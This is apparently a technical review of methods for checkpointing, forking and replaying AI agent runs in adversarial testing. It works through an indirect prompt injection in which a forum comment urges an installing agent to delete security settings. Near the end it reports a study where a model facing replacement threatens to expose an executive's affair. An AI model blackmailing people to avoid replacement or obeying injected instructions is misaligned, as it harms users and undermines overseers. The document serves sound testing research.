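# Checkpointing, replay and mid-task starts in adversarial testing of AI agents

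## What a partial run is and what it must reproduce

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many turns, together with the software that runs it. Developers and outside researchers attack agents to learn how they fail, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming. Some attacks arrive in the first message, but others are in a file or web page that the agent opens only after a long stretch of ordinary work. A tester who starts from the beginning has to repeat that work in every test of such an attack.

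Testers therefore often start partway through a task. A partial run is any test that starts after the first step, from a state the tester has saved, replayed or written. In a whole run, the agent starts at the first step and reaches every later state itself. Partial runs use fewer resources and are easier to repeat. Their results apply to real use only to the extent that an agent started at step 31 behaves like one that completed the first 30 steps itself.

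### How an agent run proceeds

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Here, a turn is one pass through this loop, including its action and result. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. A trajectory is the ordered record of messages, actions and tool results.

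Codex resends the whole history with every call because the service doesn't store the conversation between calls. The total data sent therefore grows with the square of the number of turns, although caching keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to linear. Resending the history also makes partial runs possible, because at turn 31 the model has access to turns 1 to 30 only through what the software sends and what earlier actions left on the machine.

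Suppose a user asks an agent to install an unfamiliar program on a Linux machine, and the job takes 40 turns. The agent inspects the system, tries to install the program, meets an error about a missing library and edits a configuration file. At turn 30 it opens a forum thread about the error. One comment mixes correct installation steps with an instruction to delete a directory of security settings first, on the pretext that the installation requires it. Turn 31 is the agent's first decision after reading the comment. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while working. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 test cases of this kind for agents that operate a computer. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment.

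A tester with 100 wordings of the comment, each tried five times, needs 500 whole runs, or 20,000 turns. The comment appears only after 15,000 of those turns have been spent, counted across all runs, and some runs may never reach it. Liao and colleagues found in preliminary trials that GPT-4o often failed to navigate to the hostile page, so those failed runs didn't show how it would have behaved there. They added a setting in which scripted actions bring the computer to that page and the agent then takes over.

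Whether an action is safe can depend on evidence from much earlier in the interaction. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, calls this trajectory dependence. For example, the user may have said at the outset that the security settings must stay as they are, or the agent may have gained administrator rights at turn 12. Showing the agent the comment in a fresh conversation, without the 30 turns, would take even less compute but would leave out such evidence. A realistic test therefore needs the prefix, the part of the trajectory before the test begins, in some form.

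### What determines the action at turn 31

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, treats the next action as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the standing instruction, the latest observation and what the agent retrieves from memory. A tester needs to reproduce more than these three inputs, because the prepared state must also support turns 32 to 40.

| Component | In the installation task | Can the tester save it? | Copy it to other continuations? | Invent it? |
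|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible messages | The request, 30 turns of commands and outputs, the forum page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | The model's working before each command | Yes, though often only in encrypted form | Only where the receiving model and account can read it | On models whose weights the tester holds |
| Notes and memory files | A to-do file, a summary of the early turns | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the provider encrypts them |
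| Environment state | Packages, configuration files, running programs, the forum's database | Local parts; remote services rarely | Same limits | Yes, at the risk of contradictions |
| Random sampling | The draw that picks the words of turn 31 | Only on models the tester runs | Same limit | No |

Hidden reasoning causes the most trouble at present. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services return it in encrypted blocks, which the agent's software sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, any reasoning text a customer can read is a summary, and the blocks that accompany tool calls must go back unedited. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that, on the company's newest models, a block stays valid only while the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message remain unchanged. After a change, the request fails unless the customer has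 chosen to have the service drop the block and let the model continue without it. A help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes the rule as a defence against customers who extract Claude's reasoning to train other models. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

The rule affects some tests far more than others. In the installation task, the tester puts a new version of the hostile comment in the latest tool result. No reasoning follows it yet, so all 30 turns of reasoning remain valid. If the tester instead rewrites the error message from turn 12, every reasoning block from turn 13 onward becomes invalid.

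How much a lost reasoning block matters probably depends on the length of the task. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small open models move files whose locks changed during the episode, and counted attempts to move locked files. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning afresh at each turn cut the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points in eight-turn episodes. Also keeping earlier reasoning cut it by a further 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping earlier reasoning reduced violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. A 40-turn task with a larger model lies well outside that range, but the trend gives a tester reason to keep the blocks. Mouseli and Moayedi also gave the agent reasoning written for a slightly different history, and the agent acted on it even where it contradicted the agent's own history. A tester who writes the reasoning for turn 31 therefore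 largely chooses the action as well.

Memory files are ordinary files, but the tester has to save all of them because a later turn may retrieve a note that earlier turns did not. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, Codex replaces the older messages with a shorter, summarized list that includes an encrypted item. The tester can restore this item but can't read or edit it.

Environment state is everything outside the model that its actions can change or read. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) points out that for an agent that only converses, the conversation log is the entire state. For an agent that installs software, the state also includes its files and the memory of running programs. A snapshot of the machine does not capture remote services such as a cloud account. Very little of this state appears in the messages. *Agentic World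 Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company workspace whose state may include millions of files, service settings and logs, while the agent receives one record or one error at a time.

A snapshot can leave out a small piece of state that changes how the run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored byte-identical snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. With a fixed program in place of a language model, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 states at a 5% failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The snapshots lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the experimenters restored that position, the continuations matched the original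 run in all 24 states. The final task scores had matched throughout, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the fault.

The model's own randomness also makes a run hard to reproduce exactly. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the conversation history as a state from which the model produces a distribution of continuations. One remedy is to set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, but Anthropic's current models do not accept a non-default temperature. Two continuations of a perfectly restored turn 30 can therefore differ at turn 31. For this reason, Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay, where continuations match step for step, from the weaker requirement that the restored and original states give the same distribution of continuations. For a model accessed through a provider's service,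 usually only the weaker requirement is realistic, and checking it takes repeated continuations from both states.

### Fork, altered-step replay and prefilled history

The three kinds of partial run differ in where the first 30 turns come from.

To fork the installation task, the tester lets the agent work until it is about to open the forum thread, then saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the environment state and message history. The tester runs separate continuations from the checkpoint, called forks, and puts a different comment on the forum page in each. The 30 turns before the checkpoint and 500 forks of ten turns each add up to 5,030 turns, whereas running the whole task 500 times would take 20,000.

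In altered-step replay, the tester changes one step of a finished recording and runs the task again from there. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures, specifies the change as a step number and a replacement action. Its software re-executes the recorded actions up to that step, checks that every observation matches the recording byte for byte, executes the replacement and lets the same agent continue. If the recorded agent ignored the hostile comment at turn 31, the tester could replace that turn with a command that lists the contents of the security directory, and watch whether the agent goes on to delete it. As a control, *ReplayRCA* replays the original action in the same way with new continuations, because the outcome might have differed on a second run even without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model generate a step again and measures how the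 distribution of outcomes shifts.

With a prefilled history, the tester places, for example, 30 turns in the model's context and presents them as the model's own, so the agent need not have done any of the earlier work. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguish three places for such text: inside the reasoning, at the start of an answer, or as a complete past turn. Long-task tests mostly need complete past turns. Providers restrict prefilling to varying degrees. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a half-written final answer, but Anthropic's documentation allows turns from another company's model as text and tool calls. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 returns an error when tool calls in the current exchange lack the signature attached to the model's reasoning. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* offers a placeholder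 for imported calls, as a last resort that harms performance. The machine's state must also match the prefilled history. If the history shows the agent installing a library at turn 14 but the library is not on the disk, a directory listing at turn 32 exposes the contradiction.

In a whole run, the hostile comment is on the forum from the start, and the agent may find it at turn 31, at turn 18, or not at all if it solves the library error without opening the thread.

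### On-policy and off-policy prefixes

A prefix is on-policy if the tested model produced it in the same setting, and off-policy if anyone or anything else did. The fork above is on-policy because the agent under test carried out all 30 turns with the same instructions and tools. Those turns would be off-policy for a newer version of the model. A history that the tester wrote is off-policy for every model. Altered-step replay replaces the action at turn 31, which adds one off-policy step to an otherwise on-policy record. Changing only the forum page does not alter the agent's own turns.

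*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses off-policy prefixes to test models that cannot reliably start a task because they have not yet learned to follow instructions. It takes the opening steps from an instruction-trained model's run, checks that they do not give away the solution, and supplies the same steps to every model tested, which makes their scores easier to compare. In the installation task, the equivalent would be to give five companies' agents the same 30 turns. The comparison would be fair in that all five would start from the same situation, but perhaps none of them would have got into it, and some models can tell that earlier turns are not their own.

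### Finding attacks and estimating rates

A tester may want to find an attack that works or to estimate how often attacks work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that testers traditionally used red teaming to discover weaknesses and now increasingly use it to produce numbers, chiefly the attack success rate. This rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

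A tester who only wants to find an attack can start from almost any point in a run. They can choose the checkpoint that looks most vulnerable, reword the comment after each failure and stop at the first success. An off-policy prefix does little harm here, because the tester can treat a success as provisional and confirm it with a few whole runs. However, the number of tries in such a search can't be used as an estimate of the attack's success rate.

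An estimate needs a population to refer to. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which defines success, the attacker goals in scope and the conditions the attacker works under. The rate also depends on how successes are counted. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and recorded a success if any run succeeded. Under that rule, a comment that works in 20% of independent runs has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of being recorded as a success. The rule suits a search for weaknesses but overstates the risk of a single encounter. The definition of success also affects the rate. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of Liao and colleagues' cases and completed it in 66.2%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges of harmful answers on identical outputs from chat models, and in one comparison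 the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

Partial runs add a difficulty of their own. Let p(h) be the chance that the attack succeeds after a particular prefix h. The success rate over whole runs is then

P(success) = P(the agent reads the comment) × the average of p(h) over the prefixes with which it arrives there.

Five hundred forks from one checkpoint estimate p(h) precisely for a single h. They give no information about how often the agent reaches the comment, or about the other prefixes it might arrive with. Attack success can be much lower in whole runs. On 50 tasks that Liao and colleagues had picked for their high success rates, attacks on a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent succeeded in 100% of cases when runs started from the hostile page and 50% when they started from the first step. A tester who wants an overall success rate should choose the comments in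 advance, take checkpoints from many separate whole runs, and count the runs that never reach the comment.

When whole runs almost never succeed, testers may have only results from states they prepared themselves. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, and start the agent afresh at each one. To estimate the risk of the complete task from those results, they must assume that success rates measured from prepared states are an upper bound on the rates from any state the agent reaches itself. They call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it.

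## Saving and restoring the agent's environment

A success rate measured from a prepared state means little if the tester has not properly restored that state. The tester can restore the message history to any turn by cutting off the text there, but the machine is harder to restore. Xu and colleagues describe three ways to do it: running the recorded commands again from a clean start, loading a saved copy of the machine (a snapshot), or undoing the later actions one by one.

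### Re-execution, snapshots and reverse operations

To re-execute, the tester starts a clean machine and runs the commands from all 30 turns in order, without querying the model. This needs almost no storage because the tester keeps only the list of commands. Restoring takes longer as the prefix grows, and a compilation that took ten minutes in the original run takes ten minutes again at every restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed this method on agents repairing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults. Restores took 14.2 seconds on average, with 51% of that time spent re-executing commands, 45% restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and the rest copying files.

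A command can also have a different effect the second time. An installation command may fetch a newer version of a package, and a command that sent an email will send another one. The byte-for-byte check in *ReplayRCA* catches such a difference only if it appears in a command's output.

Restoring a snapshot lets the tester start at turn 30 without replaying the earlier turns. The time this takes depends on how much data the machine holds and which tool copies it. Xu and colleagues timed one save plus one restore for six mechanisms, after changing up to 2 GB of memory or files. CRIU is a Linux tool that writes running processes to disk. Docker and Podman run programs in containers, isolated environments that share the host's operating system. Checkpoint-lite is the researchers' prototype.

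| Mechanism | What it saves | Nothing changed | 2 GB of memory changed | 2 GB of files changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Processes and memory | 0.06 s | 1.4 s | Saves no files |
| Docker | Files | 0.42 s | Saves no memory | 6.9 s |
| Podman | Files | 0.84 s | Saves no memory | 12.9 s |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 1.7 s | 18.2 s | 26.6 s |
| Checkpoint-lite | Both | 0.42 s | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
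| AWS virtual machine | Whole machine | 353 s | No figure | No figure |

Checkpoints take up less storage if each one saves only what changed since the last, rather than a full copy of the machine. In Dong and colleagues' runs, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for software agents, saves the files after every turn by adding only the disk blocks that the turn wrote. Saving only the changes is also faster. For a program with 8 GB of memory, *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a snapshot this way 74 times as fast as with a full copy.

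Reverse operations can restore an earlier state without a copy of the machine. For each action, the tester defines an operation that cancels it, such as deleting a database row that the agent inserted. To go back from turn 40 to turn 30, the tester cancels the last ten turns in reverse order. Xu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for general use because many actions, such as deleting a file or sending data over a network, have no reverse operation.

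Software can undo an agent's changes to a database. Guo and colleagues placed software between the agent and the database. It copies the affected rows before each change and afterwards records which rows changed. To undo the change, it puts the old rows back and deletes the new ones. On 50 database tasks, saving after every request and rolling back both the database and the local machine added 3% to the completion time.

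However, the software rejects any request it cannot reverse, so it may reject some that an ordinary database would accept. The method also assumes that nobody else changes the data in the meantime. If forks run in parallel, undoing one fork's changes could erase another's work. Guo and colleagues therefore block a fork's access to the database unless the database can create separate branches of itself. Without such branches, a tester with 500 forks would have to run them one after another or give each its own database.

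### What a snapshot must cover

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how often tasks still end correctly after a partial restore. They used 50 command-line tasks that an agent had already solved in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They interrupted each task at a random point, restored part of the state and ran the rest of the recorded actions. The share of tasks that ended correctly was 6% when they restored only the message history and 48% when they also restored the files. Neither method restored running processes or their memory.

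The missing processes matter more for some tasks than for others. In a larger test, history and files were enough for every SWE-bench task, where success depends on a final change to the code. They were enough for only 28% of Terminal-Bench tasks with one agent and 42% with another, because later commands often relied on a program that an earlier command had left running.

In the installation task, the agent may have started a local database at turn 9 and activated a software environment at turn 15. The database may hold recent changes in memory that it has not written to disk. The shell, the program that accepts the agent's commands, holds the current directory, the active environment and any variables the agent has set. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that saving the shell process alone is not enough, because an interactive shell also depends on the terminal device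 attached to it. If the restore loses the shell session, a command that worked at turn 29 can fail at turn 31 with "command not found".

An agent that works through a browser also has open tabs, login cookies and half-completed forms that need to be saved. Saving the whole virtual machine captures whatever part of this state is held locally. According to Amazon's cloud documentation page *Working with snapshots*, a snapshot of one of AWS's small virtual machines captures the disk, the memory of all running processes, and open files and connections.

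Even a copy of the files can be incomplete. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores a workspace but loses empty directories and all file permissions except the one that marks a file as executable. The tool also doesn't roll back the version history if the repository is at the top of the workspace. The lost permissions could matter in the installation task. For example, if a private key is restored as readable by every user, a program that checks for this may not start, and the agent will see an error that nothing in its history caused.

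*SPROUT* avoids the problem of saving running processes by requiring every command to finish within its turn. All lasting state is therefore on disk, and a copy of the files is enough. This rule is sensible for training, but in an adversarial test it excludes any attack in which the agent leaves a harmful program running. It also puts the tested agent under a restriction that the deployed agent may not have.

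### DeltaBox, Crab, StateFork and Waypoint

DeltaBox speeds up each save and restore. Its filesystem is a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. To save, DeltaBox makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty layer above it. To restore, it selects the layers that belonged to the checkpoint and adds a new empty one, which takes 0.19 milliseconds.

To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox uses the operating system's fork operation, which duplicates a running process. The agent process duplicates itself between actions, and the duplicate stays frozen. DeltaBox restores the checkpoint by duplicating the frozen process. This is quick because the new process shares the frozen one's memory until it changes something. DeltaBox also writes a CRIU copy to disk in the background. It restores from that copy if it has discarded the frozen process to free memory, or if several threads or processes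 were running at the checkpoint.

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on tree search, in which an agent tries several continuations from saved states and pursues the most promising. A save took 10.8 milliseconds, all while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. A restore took 1.9 milliseconds from a frozen process and 9.3 from disk. On the same workload, restores took 425 and 644 milliseconds respectively with E2B and CubeSandbox, two products that snapshot whole virtual machines. Saving and restoring took up 39–51% of total running time with these products and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

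The speed comes partly from running many forks inside one virtual machine. The forks share the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's code repository, and DeltaBox does not save these. That is acceptable for bug fixing but risky in an adversarial test. If the agent in one fork obeys the hostile comment and deletes a system-wide security directory, the other forks may lose it too. Running each fork in its own virtual machine is slower but confines the damage to that fork.

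Crab saves less often. After each turn, a monitor in the host's kernel checks which files and processes have changed since the last save. The command alone often doesn't show this, because a call that runs a script looks the same whether the script changes a hundred files or none. Depending on what has changed, Crab saves the files, the processes, both or nothing. No save was needed for 87% of turns with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, and for 70% and 75% with the two other agents. Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 turns by hand and found that the monitor had missed no changes.

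Most of the benefit appears when many agents share a host. With 96 agents on one server, saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab kept each task within 1.9% of its undisturbed time, even with one crash and restore per task. Half of the saves took 0.1 seconds or less, and 99% took no more than about a second. All tasks ended correctly after the restore. However, Wu and colleagues replayed recorded model outputs in these runs, so the results show that Crab restored the environment intact, but not whether a live agent would have continued as before.

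DAPLab's StateFork provides a single set of commands for creating, saving and restoring an environment with Docker, Podman, CRIU, virtual machines and other mechanisms. A tester can therefore repeat an attack with a different mechanism without rewriting the agent. DAPLab lists support for graphical applications as future work.

Waypoint is DAPLab's own mechanism for use with StateFork. Formerly called checkpoint-lite, it combines a layered filesystem with CRIU and a persistent shell session (DAPLab, *Waypoint*, 2026). DAPLab compared several mechanisms on Terminal-Bench. Twenty independent attempts per task, each from a clean start, took more than two hours and solved under 30% of the tasks. Tree search with Waypoint matched that result in under ten minutes and then passed it.

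The same search did about as well as the twenty attempts when it used Docker, and worse when it used Podman and CRIU, even though that combination saves more state. DAPLab attributes the worse result to slow saves and to the missing terminal session, which confused the agent. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that restoring part of the memory is not always better than restoring none.

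### What a local restore cannot bring back

A snapshot of a machine does not include the other end of its network connections. If the agent was logged in to a remote service at turn 30, the service's state has changed since then, and the restored connection no longer matches it. The *snapshot support* documentation for Firecracker, the software that runs AWS's small virtual machines, does not guarantee that network connections survive a restore. At turn 31 the agent may therefore get a timeout or a request to log in again that did not occur in the original run.

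The clock can also cause problems, because a restored machine may continue from the time at which the tester saved it. In *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a discussion on the hosting company Fly.io's forum, a user reported that cryptographic signatures failed until the clock caught up. Once the clock is corrected, though, a login token that was valid for an hour may have expired, and the agent can run a command that prints the date and find that three days have passed since its previous turn.

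AWS warns that forks from one snapshot also start with the same identifiers, secrets and random seeds. A program that fails at random may then fail at the same moment in all 500 forks, and the tester would count one accident 500 times. Forks meant to estimate a rate therefore need fresh randomness in each copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a number that changes when someone clones a virtual machine, so that software inside can detect the copy and renew its secrets. An exact replay needs the old random state instead, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp had to restore the position in the random-number stream to make continuations match.

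The most serious problems involve actions that have already reached someone else. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent carry out a transaction with a simulated outside service, then restored the agent to a point before it. The transaction went through twice in all ten trials, which never happened in ten trials without a restore. The service did not detect the repeat because the agent had written the second request slightly differently. But if a step needs a single-use approval, it can succeed in the original run and fail after a restore, because the agent still holds the approval but the service may have marked it as used.

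*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording irreversible effects and returning the recorded result after a restore. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by simulating the tool results or by running copies of the outside services inside the test environment, as the benchmark WebArena does with its websites.

### When the history and the environment disagree

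A restored message history can be newer or older than the files on the machine. If the history is restored without the files, it may describe things the machine lacks, such as an installed library that is not on the disk. A badly matched prefilled history creates the same contradiction. If the files are newer than the history, the agent may repeat a step it has already completed. Wu and colleagues give the example of a command that adds the letter "b" to a file containing "a". If the agent is restored to the turn before that command but the machine was saved after it, the agent runs the command again and produces "abb" instead of "ab". Crab prevents this by answering the agent's repeated requests with the model's recorded replies until the history matches the files.

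Running processes can also become inconsistent with the files. Dong and colleagues point out that if the files are restored while a process keeps running, the process still holds the file contents from before the restore in memory. In the installation task, the program might keep using a configuration that is no longer on the disk. The agent would then read one setting in the file and observe another in the program's behaviour.

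Software that helps agents recover may deliberately create a mismatch between the machine's state and the message history. When Guo and colleagues roll the machine back, they keep the later messages and add a notice describing the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts, which helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake. In a fork for adversarial testing, this would ruin the comparison, because the agent would know about the rollback and might already have read the hostile comment. The tester has to restore the history from the same moment as the machine, as *SPROUT* does after each turn.

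A live agent may try to repair a mismatch. Wu and colleagues repeated their 50-task experiment with a live model in place of recorded actions. When only the history was restored, the success rate rose from 6% with recorded actions to 28% with the live model, presumably because the agent rebuilt some of what was missing. When both history and files were restored, it fell from 48% to 34%. They attribute the fall to the agent's repair attempts, which took it further from the original run, though a difference of seven tasks could also be due to chance. In an attack test, such repairs could make the attack either less or more likely to succeed. An agent that uses its turns to reinstall a library may never open the forum thread, while one facing an unexplained error may be more willing to follow a comment that promises to fix it.

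### The unchanged-restore test

To find out whether a restore is good enough, the tester can restore a checkpoint, change nothing and see whether the agent carries on as it did before. The original run supplies only one continuation from each checkpoint, so the test needs many runs:

1. Complete 40 whole runs of the task. In each, save a checkpoint at turn 30 and let the run continue to its end.
2. Restore each checkpoint and execute the original actions from turn 31 onward, without the model. Compare the files, the running processes and the command outputs with those of the original run, leaving out details such as times and process numbers.
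3. Restore each checkpoint five more times and let the live agent continue.
4. Compare these 200 continuations with the 40 original ones. Count successful attacks, completed tasks, tool errors and turns, and note the first action after the restore.
5. Complete another 40 whole runs without saving anything.

The last step is included because saving can itself change the result. Guo and colleagues had an agent play computer games and took a snapshot after every step, without restoring any. The agent scored higher than it did without snapshots. The researchers suggest that the snapshots may have altered the game's timing.

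Identical text is the wrong criterion for the live continuations because a faithful restore would often fail it. Random sampling can make the text differ after a perfect restore, and Zheng and colleagues note that small rounding differences in the processors can change the output even at temperature zero. A faulty restore could also pass for several turns if the missing library only matters at turn 36. Exact comparison belongs in step 2, where no model is involved. It would have exposed the missing random-number position in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment.

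For the live continuations, the tester compares distributions. Let Y₀ be 1 if the attack succeeded in the original continuation from a checkpoint and 0 if it failed, and let Y₁ to Y₅ be the same for the five restored ones. The difference to examine is

D = the average, over all checkpoints, of (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅)/5 − Y₀.

If the restore is faithful and the continuations are independent, all six outcomes from a checkpoint come from the same distribution, so any of them was equally likely to be the original. The tester can therefore pick one of the six at random from each checkpoint, treat it as the original and recalculate D, repeating this several thousand times. If the real D lies outside the middle 95% of these values, the restore has probably changed the agent's behaviour. Comparing outcomes within each checkpoint also accounts for some prefixes leaving the agent much more vulnerable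 than others.

A small test can easily miss a real difference. If the attack succeeds 20% of the time from every checkpoint, 40 checkpoints with five restored continuations each determine D only to within about 14 percentage points. Running 50 continuations per checkpoint would improve that by about one point, because each checkpoint still has only one original ending. To get within five points, the tester needs about 300 checkpoints, which requires 300 whole runs. The exact comparison in step 2 uses far fewer resources and should come first.

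A successful test applies only to similar tasks and the same method of saving. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, restoring the history and files worked for every SWE-bench task but failed for most Terminal-Bench tasks. A tester who moves from code repair to server administration therefore has to repeat the test.

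## Replaying a recorded run with one step changed

Once a restore passes the unchanged-restore test, the tester can alter one thing at the restored point and see what difference it makes. Suppose a recording of the installation task shows the agent reading the hostile comment at turn 30 and ignoring it. To find out whether another comment would have worked, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a step in the recording, and restore the machine and the message history to the moment just before it.
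2. Change a message, a tool result or an action at that step.
3. Let the agent make every later decision itself until the task ends.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, because the agent's decisions vary between continuations.
5. Restore the same point just as often without the change, and compare the outcomes.

The last step is a control, in which the run continues from the restored step with nothing changed. *ReplayRCA* did this from a random step in each of 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The control should start from the same step as the change, because the chance of success can vary within a run. In one 44-step run that had failed because of a missing or incomplete email, unchanged continuations succeeded in none of five tries from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Five tries give only a rough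 estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 20% to 40%, a tester needs about 80 continuations with the change and 80 without.

The control must also match the kind of change. If the tester rewrites the forum comment, the agent chooses its action at turn 31 again in both groups. If the tester replaces the action at turn 31, the control repeats the recorded action, and the agent starts choosing its own actions at turn 32 in both groups.

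### Five interventions

*Causal Agent Replay* describes a run as a chain of causes:

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here sₖ is everything the model reads before acting at step k: the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the message history. The action aₖ is a random draw from π(· | sₖ), the model's distribution over possible actions, and oₖ is the tool's result. The outcome y is a score between 0 and 1. In the installation task, y could be 1 if the agent deletes the security directory and 0 otherwise.

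An intervention sets one of these variables by hand and lets the agent decide everything afterwards. The tester estimates the resulting distribution of outcomes from repeated continuations. *Causal Agent Replay* defines five interventions:

| Intervention | What the tester does | In the installation task |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws the action again from the same model | Lets the agent decide turn 31 again after the same comment |
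| Action | Forces a chosen action | Makes turn 31 a listing of the security directory |
| Observation | Replaces a tool result | Shows a different comment at turn 30 |
| Context | Edits the history | Removes the user's request to leave the security settings alone |
| Policy | Changes the model from that step on | Gives turn 31 to a newer version of the model |

Replacing an observation comes closest to a real injection attack, since the forum comment is the only thing the attacker controls. The tester should change the forum page itself as well as the recorded result, or an agent that reloads the page will find the old comment. The other interventions help explain why an attack worked. In this model, sₖ contains only text, not the environment state. The demonstrations in *Causal Agent Replay* use mocked tools, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects.

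### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Suppose that in another recording the agent did delete the directory, with a command at turn 33. It may have decided to do so earlier. Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible step works poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* cites a best accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark, and instead proposes resampling each step in turn and counting how often the bad outcome recurs.

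Resampling one step also resamples every later step, which makes the effect of a single step hard to isolate. Suppose the agent decides at turn 31 whether to follow the comment, chooses to follow it 20% of the time, and then always carries out the deletion at turn 33. If the tester resamples turn 31, the deletion recurs in 20% of continuations. If the tester resamples turn 28, where the agent only listed a folder, the agent still goes on to read the comment and decide afresh, so the deletion again recurs in 20% of continuations and the two steps appear equally important.

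*Causal Agent Replay* resolves this with a point-of-commitment rule, which defines the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, resampling turn 31 prevents most deletions and resampling turn 33 changes nothing, so the rule selects turn 31 as the last step where a new decision can still rescue the run.

The step that the rule picks depends on the number of continuations. If the agent would back out at turn 33 in 5% of cases, it would often back out in none of 20 continuations, and the rule would place the commitment too early. A tester should therefore report the number of continuations alongside the step.

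Blaming a single step is also wrong when a failure requires two. The deletion might have required the agent to gain administrator rights at turn 12 and obey the comment at turn 31. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It holds different combinations of steps at their recorded actions, resamples the rest, and averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. In an artificial example, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The exact share for each step is 0.455, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. It estimated about zero for a third, irrelevant step. All its tests against a known answer use artificial runs, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

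### Choosing where to fork

The place to intervene is obvious in a test of the forum comment, but less so when the tester wants to know which of the 30 earlier decisions made the agent vulnerable. Forking at all of them would take too many runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, faced the same problem in training software agents. They restored up to four steps of each run, sampled a different action at each and let the agent finish. They then used the difference between the two final results as the training signal for the original action.

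They ranked steps by the formula

score = H × (1 + 0.6c).

H is the model's uncertainty about the action, measured from the probabilities of the words in its tool call. The value c depends on the type of action: 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. At equal uncertainty, an edit therefore scores 1.6 times as much as a read. Steps with H of 0.4 or less were ineligible.

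They compared this ranking with random steps, evenly spaced steps, uncertainty alone and action type alone. Combining uncertainty and action type trained a better agent than using either alone. One fork per run raised the share of solved tasks in SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 percentage points, four forks by 5.3 and sixteen by 5.6, so a few forks gave most of the benefit. However, better training is only indirect evidence that the top-ranked steps determine the outcome.

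An adversarial tester would have to adapt the formula. It gives the lowest weight to reading, which is how an injection reaches the agent, and it skips steps where the model is nearly certain. An agent that almost always obeys a hostile comment would be nearly certain at the step where it obeys, so the formula would skip that step. The tester should therefore add every step that follows outside material. If the provider does not supply word probabilities, the tester can roughly measure uncertainty by sampling each step ten times and counting the different actions.

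### Writing the changed step or sampling it

The easiest way for a tester to force an action is to write it themselves, but the agent may react differently to a step it would not have produced. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using the written reasoning of open models. In their main scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose him. A related scenario measured whistleblowing.

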